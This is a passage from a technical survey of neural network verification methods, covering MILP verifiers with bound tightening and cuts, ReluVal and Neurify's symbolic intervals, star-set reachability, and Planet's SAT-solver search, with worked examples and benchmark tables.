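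Without progressive tightening, the search tree stays the same size, since the extra LPs only refine bounds that no longer matter. With the symmetric encoding, the verifier is about 1,300 times slower and spends 97% of its time computing bounds. Presumably the looser relaxation leaves more ReLUs unstable in each layer, and each one needs its own LPs over looser constraints.

These figures are dated, since they come from Gurobi 7.5 on eight virtual processors, and the choice of network favours methods that bound well before they branch. MIPVerify settled over 95% of the images without exploring any nodes. On a network of the same architecture trained on adversarial examples, which Tjeng and colleagues also tested, MIPVerify needed 136 seconds and 750 nodes. That network had 546 unstable ReLUs per image on average, compared with 121 for the first. Solve time also depends on more than the number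 of unstable ReLUs, because a much larger image classifier with 1,906 of them took only 15 seconds.

Verification time also depends on the solver. On the network in the table, MIPVerify took 3.52 seconds per image with Gurobi, compared with 18.92 and 35.78 with the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK. All three received the same kind of encoding, so the tenfold gap between Gurobi and GLPK comes from the solvers themselves. The experiment does not show how much of the gap is due to faster LP code, better branching or the additional techniques described below.

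Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, took the step that the MIPVerify experiments had left out and computed limits with MILPs. To keep these small, they included only a window of a few consecutive layers in each, moved the window through the network, and gave each MILP 30 seconds. They compared the result with interval limits and with CROWN, which passes linear bounds backwards through the layers, on 85 digit-recognition queries from VNN-COMP:

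| Source of the limits | Unstable ReLUs per query | Queries settled in 20 minutes | Mean total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 37 | 712 |
| CROWN | 302 | 62 | 349 |
| MILPs over a window | 102 | 80 | 155 |

The small MILPs ran on 512 processor threads, so the running times somewhat understate the computation the method needs. With a short time limit, methods that need less computation settled more queries. These nested MILP searches can get past the limits of the triangle relaxation because they branch.

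### What else a solver does

Modern MILP solvers use branch-and-cut. At each node they solve the LP relaxation. If a binary variable is fractional in the solution, they either add inequalities that exclude that solution or branch on a variable. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP) A Primer on the Basics* lists presolve, cutting planes, heuristics and parallelism, but not the branching rule or the search order, among the biggest contributors to progress in the field.

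Presolve rewrites the problem before the search begins. Gurobi (2022) lists its purposes as making the model smaller, speeding up the linear algebra, tightening the formulation and finding substructure. MIPVerify's own computation of bounds is a presolve step that uses the network's layers. In Algorithm 1, the branch-and-bound procedure of Bunel and colleagues, presolve belongs mainly to the bounding method. It works on the whole query, so it passes nothing between branches, but its benefits appear mostly in the search. *ORDO* (2026), which chooses the order of presolve operations, shortened total solving time by 5 to 32% on a set of easy problems. Presolve itself took too little time to explain the savings, which came from the different search trees it produced.

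A cut is an extra linear inequality that removes false solutions of the relaxation but no true ones. In the toy network, the cut a − b ≥ s removes the false point s = 0, a = 0, b = 2 that the triangle relaxation allows. The cut connects two ReLUs, so relaxing one ReLU at a time could not produce it. Cuts that the solver derives from the whole query before branching are part of the bounding method. If the solver derives a globally valid cut inside one branch and applies it in others, it is no longer doing plain branch-and-bound.

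Bounding and branching are also less independent than the three settings suggest. *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations* (2024) added rounds of cuts to general MILPs and measured the resulting search tree. It supplied the optimal value in advance, so the search order could not affect the tree's size. On one problem, a single round of cuts made the tree more than 20 times larger, although cuts can only tighten the relaxation. Branching rules use the LP solution to choose variables, so they may choose worse ones after the cuts change that solution. The tree never grew when the cuts had closed more than 20% of the gap between the relaxation and the optimum.

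Primal heuristics look for solutions in which every binary variable is 0 or 1. In a verification query, such a solution gives the network's actual output on some input, and it is a counterexample if that output is low enough. The heuristics therefore serve as compute_UB in Algorithm 1. They cannot shrink the tree of an UNSAT query if the threshold is already fixed at zero, as Zhao and colleagues did by setting Gurobi's cutoff parameter to 0.

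Algorithm 1 has no equivalent of restarts. *Probabilistic Lookahead Strong Branching via a Stochastic Abstract Branching Model* (2023) defines a restart as deleting every node of the tree while keeping the solver's observations of how much each variable improves the bound. The survey *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) describes restarts as a way to reconfigure the solver based on the search so far. After a restart, observations from one branch can change the splits in every later branch. This fails the test for plain branch-and-bound only mildly, as does a running score of useful ReLUs.

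Conflict analysis is the real exception, because it turns the contradiction at an infeasible node into a conflict clause that holds in every branch. In a MILP, the clause takes the form of a linear inequality. If δ3 = 1, δ7 = 0 and δ9 = 1 cannot hold together, the solver can add

δ3 − δ7 + δ9 ≤ 1,

which excludes exactly that combination of phases.

*Experiments with Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Witzig, Berthold and Heinz, 2016) reports that most major MILP solvers include conflict analysis. One version traces the contradiction through the limits on individual variables, as SAT solvers do, and another starts from an infeasible LP. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a third version, added to the open-source solver SCIP as an option, that combines the linear inequalities themselves. This is harder than learning a clause because the new inequality has to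 hold throughout the search and still rule out the node that failed. *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (2024) gives an example in which adding two constraints yields one that is valid everywhere but no longer excludes the failed node.

The middle reading of the unifying claim, about a verifier's actual run, therefore fails for a MILP verifier whose solver learns from conflicts. The strong reading, about speed, is less affected. According to *Improving Conflict Analysis in MIP Solvers by Pseudo-Boolean Reasoning* (2023), conflict analysis is crucial in SAT solving but plays a supplemental, if still valuable, role in MILP. It could not have affected the search for most of the images in the MIPVerify ablation, because the solver never branched on them and so had no failed branches to learn from.

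*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10* (Besançon, Bolusani and colleagues, 2025) credits SCIP's cuts and LP relaxations to mixed-integer programming, its propagation of variable limits to constraint programming, and its conflict analysis and restarts to SAT. This mixture makes "MILP verifier" a less distinct category than the name suggests.

### Cuts on a graphics processor

Ideas also passed from general solvers to specialised verifiers. By 2022 the fastest verifiers had replaced LP solvers with bound propagation. This method starts with a lower bound on the output, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU in that layer with a linear bound and repeats the step backwards until only the inputs remain. The minimum over the input box can then be computed directly. Graphics processors can do this for thousands of subproblems at once, but the versions of bound propagation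 available then could not use general cuts.

In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed that restriction with GCP-CROWN. A cut may combine the inputs and outputs of ReLUs in any layers with their binary variables. GCP-CROWN moves each cut into the objective with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Every permitted point satisfies the cut, so the added term is never positive there, and any such β gives a valid lower bound. The verifier then improves the multipliers by gradient ascent. When all the multipliers are zero, GCP-CROWN reduces to its predecessor, β-CROWN.

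The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, with its branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the ordinary processor while the graphics processor carries on with branch-and-bound, and the verifier picks up new cuts as they appear. Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on a VNN-COMP benchmark of small image classifiers. The table gives means over 100 queries on one of its three networks, with a limit of one hour per query:

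| Verifier | Time (s) | Branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 118.23 | 208,018 | 3% |
| Gurobi with tight limits | 335.50 | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.07 | 2,581 | 0% |

Gurobi explored far fewer branches than β-CROWN but took longer. GCP-CROWN had the smallest tree and the shortest time, but its speed-up over β-CROWN depends heavily on three queries that timed out. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, and together they account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. On another network, GCP-CROWN explored 111 branches to β-CROWN's 41 and was still slightly faster. The harder benchmark from 2021 gives stronger evidence, because GCP-CROWN proved 23 properties there, while the best tools in that year's competition had proved 11.

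Zhang and colleagues also examined the cuts for 39 hard properties from the 2021 benchmark. Of the 65,647 cuts, 65,301 involved several layers, and every cut used at least one binary variable. Eliminating δ from a single ReLU's encoding loses nothing for that ReLU, but it removes the kind of variable used in all these cuts. Before any branching, the cuts raised the average lower bound by 0.51 from −2.54 and proved four of the properties.

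The cuts apply to the whole query, so GCP-CROWN passes nothing from one branch to another. It still doesn't match Algorithm 1 exactly, because the bound for a subproblem depends on which cuts are available when the verifier reaches it. The verifier therefore takes the easiest subproblems first and leaves the hard ones until it has stronger cuts. Changing the search order could change the size of the tree even on an UNSAT query. Such a change is usually a sign that branches share information, but here the only cause would be that CPLEX had more time to find cuts.

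### Shrinking a subproblem without splitting it

MILP solvers routinely tighten variable bounds during the search. Verifiers based on bound propagation mostly computed the bounds inside the network once and kept them, because recomputing them all after every split was too slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens them during the search with less computation, using linear inequalities that bound propagation already produces.

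Suppose both inputs lie between −2 and 2, the property to prove is that the output is positive, and bound propagation shows that the output is at least x1 + x2 + 3. A counterexample could then only lie where x1 + x2 ≤ −3. Since x2 is at least −2, x1 can be at most −1, and the same holds for x2. This shrinks the box to a sixteenth of its original area without any splitting. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Fixing a ReLU's phase works in a similar way, because bound propagation turns "this ReLU is active" into a linear condition that the inputs must meet.

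The condition x1 + x2 ≤ −3 still excludes half the area of the smaller box. Complete clipping keeps the condition and uses it to recompute the limits of selected ReLUs directly. With one condition, the method finds the best value of a single multiplier exactly, by sorting. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a comparison inside the same verifier, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi's LP solver, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate.

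Clipping fits plain branch-and-bound well. The inequalities come from the subproblem or its ancestors, and they never affect another branch. The only adjustment to Algorithm 1 is that the new subproblems no longer cover the old one by themselves, since the bound has already dealt with the missing piece. Clipping is therefore an improvement to the bounding method, and Zhou and colleagues measured it against α,β-CROWN, the verifier into which they built it. The benchmarks below all involve splits of the input box:

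| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With complete clipping | Time without (s) | Time with complete clipping (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 169 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 2,846 |

The number of properties proved barely changed on these benchmarks, rising from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and staying at 40 and 194 on the other two. Clipping made more difference on a set of hard control problems. On the largest, a model of a quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN timed out after three days both without clipping and with relaxed clipping, but finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping.

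Running time did not shrink in proportion to the trees. On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Relaxed clipping left more subproblems there but handled each one with little computation, which cut the time to about 1,170 seconds.

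## Interval and reachability verifiers: ReluVal, Neurify and exact set propagation

Bound propagation, which GCP-CROWN and Clip-and-Verify build on, describes each neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented an early verifier of this kind, ReluVal, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. ReluVal computes a range for the output over a box of inputs, without an LP or SAT solver. If the range is too wide to answer the query, it halves the box and repeats the computation on each half. This is close to branch-and-bound, and so is Neurify, the same team's next verifier. Exact set propagation is harder to fit into that scheme because it cuts sets into pieces but rarely discards any.

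### Symbolic intervals

Plain interval arithmetic does not account for different neurons depending on the same inputs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a steering network takes a distance d between 4 and 6 and an angle t between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2d + 3t and d + t, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives the neurons ranges of 11 to 27 and 5 to 11, so it bounds the output between 0 and 22, which is too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 20. The output cannot actually reach 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at d = 6, t = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at d = 4, t = 1.

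ReluVal instead gives each neuron a lower and an upper linear expression in the inputs. Both hidden neurons in the example are always active, so the output is exactly d + 2t, which lies between 6 and 16.

ReluVal computes the lower expression for a weighted sum by combining the lower expressions of neurons with positive weights and the upper expressions of those with negative weights. For the upper expression, it swaps the two. A ReLU that is always active leaves both expressions unchanged, and one that is always inactive sets both to zero. If the ReLU is unstable, its output is no longer a linear function of the inputs, so ReluVal uses looser bounds. It replaces the lower expression with 0 and the upper expression with that expression's largest value, unless the upper expression is positive over the whole box, in which case it is kept.

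In the toy network, a = ReLU(s), b = ReLU(−s) and y = −a − b, where s = x1 + x2, and the property is y > −5. On the full box both ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal gets the same lower bound on y as plain intervals, −8, which is too low to prove the property. It then runs the network at the midpoint of the box and gets y = 0, which is not a counterexample, so it has to split the box.

ReluVal halves the range of the input with the highest score. An input's score is the width of its range times the largest gradient the output could have with respect to it. Both inputs score 4 here, and ReluVal splits the first, x1. On each half, x1 scores 2 and x2 still scores 4, so ReluVal splits x2 next.

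| Box | Range of s | Upper limits of a and b | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box | −4 to 4 | 4 and 4 | −8 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | −4 to 2 | 2 and 4 | −6 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | −2 to 4 | 4 and 2 | −6 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −4 to 0 | 0 and 4 | −4 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 and 0 | −4 |
| Opposite signs (two boxes) | −2 to 2 | 2 and 2 | −4 |

The search ends after seven boxes, four of them leaves. Plain intervals needed the same number, so the symbolic expressions don't shorten the search on this network. ReluVal drops the expressions of an unstable ReLU, and whenever both ReLUs here are stable, one is active and the other inactive. The inactive one outputs zero, so the active one's expression has nothing to cancel with.

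On ACAS Xu, bisection with symbolic intervals cut the average depth of the tree by 49% and the running time by 99.99% compared with bisection using plain intervals. Choosing which input to bisect by its gradient score, rather than in a fixed sequence, cut the running time by 96%.

ReluVal matches Algorithm 1 of Bunel and colleagues almost line by line, with the midpoint test as compute_UB. The search order is unspecified, although the reimplementation by Liu and colleagues searches depth-first by default. Wang and colleagues point out that the boxes are independent of one another, as in plain branch-and-bound, so ReluVal can process them on many threads.

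If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases across a box, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. The branch-and-bound scheme must be loosened slightly to include this optimisation, because the remaining subproblems no longer cover the box. No counterexample is missed entirely, since if a skipped point is a counterexample, so is some point at one of those ends. As with clipping, this reasoning uses no information from other branches.

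Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu, but this average is not very informative because the speed-up varied widely across the fifteen properties. On one property ReluVal took 117,243 seconds and Reluplex took 123,420, while on another ReluVal was about 24,580 times faster.

### Neurify's relaxation

Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) describe in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keeps linear expressions even for unstable ReLUs. Suppose the ReLU's input is a linear expression E that ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. Neurify bounds the output from below and above by

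u/(u − l) · E and u/(u − l) · (E − l).

Wang and colleagues call this symbolic linear relaxation. In the toy network l = −4 and u = 4 for both ReLUs, so

s/2 ≤ a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and −s/2 ≤ b ≤ (4 − s)/2.

The lower bound on y uses the two upper expressions, and s cancels:

y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (4 − s)/2 = −4.

This proves the property without a split.

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, but the lower line is weaker than the triangle's two lower sides. For a, it falls to −2 at s = −4, where the true output is 0. The permitted region is a parallelogram of area 16, twice that of the triangle. Neurify's bounds can therefore be worse than ReluVal's. On the full box, ReluVal gets a ≥ 0, which proves a > −1, whereas Neurify gets only a ≥ −2 and has to split.

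Brix and Noll (2020) changed the lower line in *Debona* to zero if l + u is negative and E otherwise. This and their other changes, together with a faster implementation, cut running time by up to 94%. They also describe Neurify as giving both lines the same slope in every layer. Wang and colleagues reject that version in their appendix as too loose, because the lower and upper expressions of a deeper neuron can have different ranges and so should have different slopes. The two descriptions may conflict because the released program differed from the paper.

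### Neurify's search

The poster for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* includes an example small enough to follow through the whole loop. The inputs p and q lie between 0 and 1, the output is

f = ReLU(2p − 3q) + ReLU(p + 4q),

and the property is f ≤ 5.5. The second ReLU is always active. The first has an input between −3 and 2, so Neurify's upper line for it is 0.4(2p − 3q + 3), which gives

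f ≤ 1.8p + 2.8q + 1.2.

A linear solver finds that the right-hand side reaches 5.8 at p = q = 1, so the bound doesn't prove the property. Neurify then runs the network at that point and gets an output of 5, so the candidate counterexample is a false alarm.

Neurify next splits on the unstable ReLU. If the ReLU is active, f = 3p + q, and the solver finds a maximum of about 3.67 subject to 2p − 3q ≥ 0. If it is inactive, f = p + 4q, which is at most 5. Both bounds are below 5.5, so the property holds.

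When several ReLUs are unstable, Neurify splits on one where the output has a large gradient with respect to the ReLU's input. Once it has split on all of them, no relaxation error remains, so the method is complete in theory. The appendix describes the search tree as depth-first, a detail that Bunel and colleagues did not specify.

In deeper layers, once an earlier ReLU has been relaxed, Neurify has only a lower and an upper expression for a neuron's input, so "this ReLU is active" is no longer a single linear condition on the inputs. Wang and colleagues write the split with one expression for simplicity. Liu and colleagues use three cases in their reimplementation: both expressions are at least zero, both are at most zero, or one is on each side of zero. The last case does not fix the ReLU's phase, but the three together cover the subproblem.

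Neurify computes symbolic interval bounds, using the tighter relaxation, and then gives the resulting expressions to an LP solver as the objective. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) also describes Neurify's bounding step as symbolic reachability analysis. Bunel and colleagues are wrong to write that Neurify calls an LP solver "instead of computing symbolic interval bounds".

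Neurify needs an LP solver because its splits add conditions such as 2p − 3q ≥ 0, which cut the input box at an angle. Over a plain box, setting each input to the right end of its range gives the minimum of a linear expression, but with such a condition, finding the minimum takes an LP. This LP's only variables are the inputs, whereas Planet's also has variables for the hidden neurons. The correction changes the description of Neurify's bounding method but not its place in the scheme. Each split produces independent linear programs, which Neurify solves in parallel, so it too satisfies the middle reading, which concerns a verifier's actual run.

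Splitting on phases can produce far fewer subproblems than splitting the input box, even with two inputs. For example, we can add an always-active neuron to the toy network to carry s forward. The property a − b − s > −0.01 holds because the left side is zero for every input. On any box that crosses the line s = 0, ReluVal's lower bound is minus the width of s's range, so it can prove the property only if s varies by less than 0.01 on that box. Covering the line takes more than 800 such boxes, while splitting on phases takes at most four leaves, however small the margin.

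Bisection scales poorly with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that dividing each input's range into N equal parts reduces ReluVal's error at least in proportion to 1/N, but this produces N^d boxes for a network with d inputs. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, ReluVal settled 15% more queries on average with Neurify's relaxation. Splitting on whether a ReLU is active or inactive, instead of bisecting inputs, added up to 65% more.

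Neurify was a large advance when it appeared in 2018. It took about a ninth of ReluVal's total time on the fifteen ACAS Xu properties, with speed-ups on individual properties ranging from 0.8 to 45 times. It was the first verifier to handle a self-driving network with 10,276 ReLUs, where it proved 80 of 220 queries, found counterexamples for 82 and timed out on the other 58 after an hour each. Brix and Noll later found that bugs in its code made it report "no adversarial example" in 2 of 7,000 analyses where one existed.

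### Exact sets

ReluVal and Neurify both overestimate what the network can output. Exact reachability methods compute the output set itself. The usual representation is a star, which consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v1, …, vm and a list of linear inequalities. The star contains every point

c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose coefficients α satisfy the inequalities. For an input box, the coefficients can be the inputs themselves.

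A layer's weights and biases change only the star's centre and directions. An inactive ReLU sets its neuron's coordinate to zero in the centre and in every direction, and an active one changes nothing. If the ReLU is unstable, the result is a union of two stars, as *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) explains. One has the extra inequality z ≥ 0, and the other has z ≤ 0 and the coordinate set to zero. The toolbox in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies this step one neuron at a time, layer by layer.

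In the toy network, the first ReLU cuts the box into a star with s ≥ 0 and one with s ≤ 0. The second ReLU needs no cut, because b is inactive throughout the first star and active throughout the second. In both stars y ranges from −4 to 0, so neither contains a violation. The search tree has three nodes, two of which are leaves.

Each star keeps its inequalities on the original inputs, so it represents a specific part of the input set, and the parts together cover the whole. Exact propagation therefore splits the query as branch-and-bound requires. But the verifier has to split unstable ReLUs in layer order, even if one in a later layer matters more, because a star cannot pass through a ReLU in the third layer until every ReLU in the first two has a phase.

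Exact propagation does almost no bounding. In Algorithm 1, compute_LB would return minus infinity until every phase is settled, and the exact minimum after that. This is a valid bounding method, since ignoring the layers not yet reached is a relaxation, but it gives no useful bound before the phases are settled. The verifier cuts a star only when both sides contain points, so it never creates an empty subproblem and ends with at most one leaf for each combination of phases that occurs. This gives some content to the weak reading, which is about the proofs a verifier finds, because it shows that every true property has a branch-and-bound proof of at most this size.

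The number of sets can still grow quickly. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the exact method is often infeasible for very large networks. On small ones it did surprisingly well. Tran and colleagues ran two ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks:

| Verifier | Property 3: settled | Time (s) | Property 4: settled | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
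| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 | 45 | 11,880 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 | 45 | 27 |
| NNV, exact stars | 45 | 1,371 | 45 | 470 |
| NNV, approximate stars | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |

Exact stars were more than 20 times faster than Reluplex, although unlike Reluplex they do not prune during the search. ReluVal was faster than exact stars, by a factor of 3 on one property and 17 on the other. The comparison somewhat favours enumeration, because Tran and colleagues left out properties 1 and 2, partly because of their long running times.

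A verifier's speed also depends on how it stores its sets. An earlier exact method cut polyhedra at the same ReLUs as exact stars do, but applying a layer's weights to a polyhedron is slow. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact stars were over 70 times faster. Because the cuts are the same, none of this speedup comes from a better bounding method, branching rule or search order. This counts against the strong reading, which attributes most differences in speed to those settings.

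### When the answer is a set

Some users need the whole output set rather than a yes-or-no answer. Tran and colleagues study a cruise control system in which a network sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds. The car's possible positions and speeds after one step are the starting set for the next, so a bound on a single number would not be enough.

Pruning is impossible for this task because every leaf contributes part of the answer. The search must continue even after it finds a violation, and the search order affects only memory use. Algorithm 1 computes a minimum and has no step that collects sets, so this task is better described as enumeration than as branch-and-bound. The middle reading applies only when the verifier uses the result to decide a query.

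A user may also want every counterexample. NNV can find them by adding the condition for a violation to each final star and keeping the inputs that satisfy it. A verifier doing this may discard parts of the input set that it has proved safe, but it can't stop at the first violation. ReluVal has a similar mode, which keeps splitting boxes that contain counterexamples. In one ACAS Xu test it divided the input set into about 262,000 boxes, proved 163,915 safe and found counterexamples in 98,229.

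### Bringing pruning back

Star sets can also be approximate. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), the verifier adds one new variable and three inequalities at an unstable ReLU instead of cutting the set. The inequalities are the three sides of the triangle relaxation, so approximate stars verify the toy network without a cut. In the ACAS Xu comparison, they verified 29 of the 42 networks that satisfy one property and 32 of the 42 that satisfy the other, in about 4% of the time that exact stars took.

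The nnenum tool, from *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), combines exact and over-approximate set propagation into a complete verifier that prunes. It takes a star partway through the network and over-approximates the set of outputs the star can reach. If that set contains no violation, nnenum drops the star without splitting it further. If the set contains a possible violation, nnenum splits the star at the next unstable ReLU and repeats the check on both parts.

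In a bachelor's thesis, Link combines exact and over-approximate steps in the opposite order. The method over-approximates first and returns to exact steps only where the approximation has introduced a false counterexample. This resembles Neurify's loop, but with stars instead of symbolic bounds.

A star-set verifier that adds over-approximation and answers a yes-or-no query satisfies the middle reading. The over-approximation provides a real bound, cutting a star at an unstable ReLU is an ordinary phase split, and what the verifier finds in one star doesn't change how it treats another.

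## Planet: a SAT solver guided by a linear relaxation

Planet splits on phases and discards subproblems with a linear relaxation, much as Neurify does, but it uses a SAT solver to run the search. The SAT solver records the reason for each dead end as a rule that applies to the rest of the search. Ehlers built Planet from two open-source programs, the SAT solver MiniSat 2.2.0 and the LP solver GLPK. Ehlers left GLPK unchanged but modified MiniSat's main search procedure to call the LP solver before branching.

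### Bounds before the search

Planet first computes limits for every node by interval arithmetic and uses them to build the triangle relaxation of the whole network. It then adds the condition that the property is violated, and minimises and maximises each node's value under these constraints. The new limits give smaller triangles, so Planet rebuilds the relaxation and repeats the process until the limits change by less than 1.0 in total. On very large networks it stops after 5,000 updates, as long as every node has had at least three.

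Including the violated property lets information pass from the output back to earlier layers. In the toy network, a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s), with s between −4 and 4. Suppose the property is a < 3. A counterexample must have a ≥ 3, and the triangle gives a ≤ (s + 4)/2, so s must be at least 2. In any counterexample a is therefore active and b inactive, which settles both phases before the search begins. These limits don't hold for every input, but they hold for every counterexample, which is enough for the search. Bunel and colleagues describe a different procedure, which computes each layer's limits from the layers before it, so the property can't tighten them.

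The tightening requires solving two LPs per node in every round. On the original version of LeNet, a digit classifier, computing a single lower bound took more than 30 minutes, so Ehlers had to use a simplified network.

Planet also handles max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs. Its relaxation requires the output to be at least as large as every input and sets an upper limit on it that depends on the inputs' lower limits. These are the tightest possible linear constraints only if the inputs have no upper limits, although Ehlers calls them the tightest without that condition. For two inputs between 0 and 1 that both equal 1, the constraints allow an output of 2.

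### The main loop

MiniSat receives two true-or-false variables for each ReLU, one for "active" and one for "inactive", with clauses that make exactly one of them true. A max-pooling unit gets one variable per input. Planet then repeats these steps:

1. MiniSat applies unit propagation to all its clauses. If they contradict each other under the current choices, it records a conflict clause and backtracks.
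2. Planet propagates the node limits through the network to find phases that follow from those already chosen. Any new phase sends it back to step 1.
3. When no more phases follow, Planet adds the chosen phases to the linear relaxation, and GLPK checks whether a solution exists. If there is none, Planet creates a conflict clause and returns to step 1.
4. If a solution exists and every phase has a value, the LP describes the network exactly, so the answer is SAT.
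5. Otherwise MiniSat picks an open variable and sets it to true. If the clauses then have no satisfying assignment left, Planet sets the variable to false instead.

The answer is UNSAT when no assignment satisfies all the clauses.

Ehlers illustrates step 2 with a max-pooling unit fed by two ReLUs. Suppose the unit's output must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If MiniSat makes one ReLU inactive, that ReLU outputs zero, so the other must be active to supply the value. This reasoning takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving an LP, so Planet can apply it after every choice, as SAT solvers do with unit propagation. Similarly, bound propagation in current branch-and-bound verifiers detects both infeasible assignments and implied phases, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026).

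### Elastic filtering

When the LP in step 3 has no solution, Planet could add a clause that rules out the current combination of phases. If the combination contains 50 phases, that clause excludes only assignments that repeat all 50. Often just a few of the phases caused the contradiction, and a clause based on only those few excludes many more assignments.

Planet looks for a smaller set by elastic filtering. Consider a network with three inputs, each between −2 and 2, and let t be their sum. Its first layer contains many ReLUs, including

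c = ReLU(t), d = ReLU(1 − t), e = ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose MiniSat makes c inactive, then e active, then d inactive. The LP then contains the conditions t ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and t ≥ 1, which cannot all hold. Propagating limits on single inputs would not reveal this conflict, because none of the three conditions narrows the range of any one input.

Planet gives each phase condition a slack variable, an amount by which the LP may violate the condition, and minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. With equal weights, the run could look like this:

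| Round | Slack for c | Slack for e | Slack for d | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | fix the slack for c at zero |
| 2 | 0 (fixed) | 0 | 1 | fix the slack for d at zero |
| 3 | – | – | – | no solution, so stop |

The LP is infeasible once the conditions for c and d are strict, regardless of e. Planet therefore records the clause "c is active or d is active". Liu and colleagues' intuition for choosing the largest slack is that fixing the most violated condition exposes the conflict sooner. The rule is greedy, so it doesn't always give the shortest possible clause, but Ehlers found the clauses much shorter than those Planet produced without filtering.

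Each round requires another LP. SMT solvers usually find a small contradictory set with less work, but Ehlers suspects that their method suits this problem less well, because so many constraints in the relaxation do not depend on the chosen phases. The evidence is the performance of the SMT solver Yices. This evidence is rather indirect, since Yices also differs from Planet in other ways, such as its use of exact arithmetic. The later verifier DeepCDCL (2024) borrowed elastic filtering, but its designers found that the filtering often took a significant amount of time. They added a variant based on binary search and moved the learning to a separate thread.

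A conflict clause has to hold throughout the search. Planet's clauses do, because Planet keeps the same triangles in every branch, so every constraint in the LP apart from the phase conditions holds for the whole query. The verifier reluBaB instead recomputes the node limits after each split, which can shrink the triangles. A clause derived from the smaller triangles would also have to include the phases that made them smaller, so tightening the relaxation within a branch would probably make the learned clauses longer.

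### What Planet learns from a feasible LP

Ehlers describes feasible LPs as the common case. To make use of them, Planet has the LP solver minimise the sum of the outputs of all ReLUs whose phases are not yet fixed. The sum also includes max-pooling units, with a tenth of the weight.

The relaxation allows a ReLU's output to be too high but never too low, so minimising the outputs tends to push them down to their correct values. This can fail, because raising one output may lower several in the next layer. For every ReLU that has the correct output, the solution shows a phase compatible with the choices made so far. Planet stores these phases together with the chosen ones as a feasible assignment. If MiniSat later reaches an assignment contained in a stored one, Planet skips the LP.

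In the example, suppose c is inactive and e is active, and the LP solution has t = 0 and d = 1. That is the correct output for d, so Planet stores "c inactive, e active, d active". If MiniSat later restarts with "d active" as its only choice, the stored phases already show that the relaxation has a solution.

A minimum above zero means that the open ReLUs cannot all be inactive, so Planet records a clause requiring a change to at least one of the phases chosen so far or at least one open ReLU to be active. If c, d and e were the network's only ReLUs, this would have prevented the conflict above. With c inactive and e active, d is at least 1, so Planet would record "c is active, or e is inactive, or d is active", which forces d to be active. In a larger network the clause lists every open ReLU, so under the same choices it forces one to be active only after all the others have become inactive.

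Ehlers's printed formula for this clause also includes ReLUs that are already active. The clause would then contain both "e is inactive" and "e is active" and could not rule out any assignment, so Ehlers presumably meant only the open ReLUs.

### How MiniSat chooses, jumps back and restarts

Bunel and colleagues write that Planet has no heuristic for choosing which phase to split on. Ehlers's algorithm leaves this choice to MiniSat, which selects variables by activity score. Eén and Sörensson explain in *An Extensible SAT-solver* that MiniSat raises a variable's score each time the variable occurs in a recorded conflict clause. After each conflict, it multiplies all scores by a constant below 1, so recent conflicts count for more. MiniSat then picks the unassigned variable with the highest score. The default constant is 0.95 in Debian's copy of MiniSat's *Solver.cc*, so a conflict's weight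 halves after about 14 more conflicts. Planet's modified version of MiniSat may use other settings.

After the conflict in the example, the scores of c and d rise and that of e does not, so MiniSat tends to branch again on the ReLUs involved in conflicts. The misunderstanding may come from Ehlers's statement, in the paper's conclusion, that Planet has no *specialised* heuristic for choosing phases. The scores use nothing specific to neural networks, but Bunel and colleagues count Reluplex's preference for often-repaired ReLUs as a heuristic, and activity scores are at least as elaborate.

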